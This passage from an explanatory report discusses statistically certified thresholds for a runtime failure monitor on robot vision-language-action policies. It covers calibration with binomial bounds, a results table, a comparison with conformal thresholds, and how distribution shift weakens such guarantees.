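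The procedure tests 181 thresholds on a set of 92 to 120 failures and 66 to 90 successes. For each threshold and each of the two targets, an exact binomial calculation gives the probability of results at least this good if the monitor's true performance were just below the target. The procedure accepts a threshold only if both probabilities are very small, so that, with 90% confidence, every accepted threshold meets both targets. It then picks the accepted threshold with the highest early recall on the calibration set. If it accepts none, it reports that it cannot support the request.

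The researchers repeated this in 14 runs on simulated tasks. For each false-alarm target, they report the highest early-recall target they could certify in at least half of the runs. The table gives the targets and the average rates in the certified runs.

| False alarms, at most | Early recall, at least | Certified runs | Familiar tasks: false alarms, early recall | New tasks: false alarms, early recall |
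|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | | |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3%, 39.2% | 9.8%, 27.1% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4%, 58.1% | 15.5%, 37.0% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2%, 68.2% | 24.5%, 50.6% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1%, 84.5% | 59.2%, 77.6% |

On familiar tasks, every certified run met both targets, but the certified recalls were low, reaching at most 65% even when alarms were allowed in half of the successful attempts. The monitor's own errors explain much of this, but the number of failures also limits the recall that can be certified. With this procedure, certifying 95% early recall would take at least 117 calibration failures, even if the monitor missed none of them. The real-robot runs each had only 12 to 14 successful attempts for calibration, so the researchers left them out of this analysis.

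Ordinary conformal thresholds, by contrast, met their false-alarm target on familiar tasks in only 57% to 71% of runs, which VLA-TuG calls a false sense of safety. This is a little harsh, because a guarantee that holds on average allows many single runs to exceed the target, and the conformal thresholds averaged 19.2% false alarms at a 20% target. VLA-TuG's procedure stays further inside its targets because it is stricter and leaves out the runs it cannot certify.

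Together, the two guarantees give a lower bound on precision of 70.7% for the targets of 20% and 35%. That figure depends on a calibration set in which about 58% of attempts fail. If 4% failed, the same targets would guarantee only 6.8% precision.

#### When the new hazards are different

Every guarantee of this kind assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. The usual condition, stated in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), is that calibration and test samples are independent draws from the same distribution. According to the study of two-armed robots, things such as worn hardware, drifting sensors and operators changing their habits break this condition in practice.

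On new tasks, VLA-TuG met its 20% false-alarm target in five of the seven certified runs and its 35% early-recall target in four. At the loosest setting, it met the false-alarm target in four of ten runs. Several runs share the same new tasks, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

Random splitting can hide this problem. Sandireddy noticed that two of the missed images were near-duplicates. A random split can put one near-duplicate in the calibration half and the other in the test half, which makes the test half more similar to the calibration half than images from a new site would be. Splitting by camera, building or recording gives a more realistic check.
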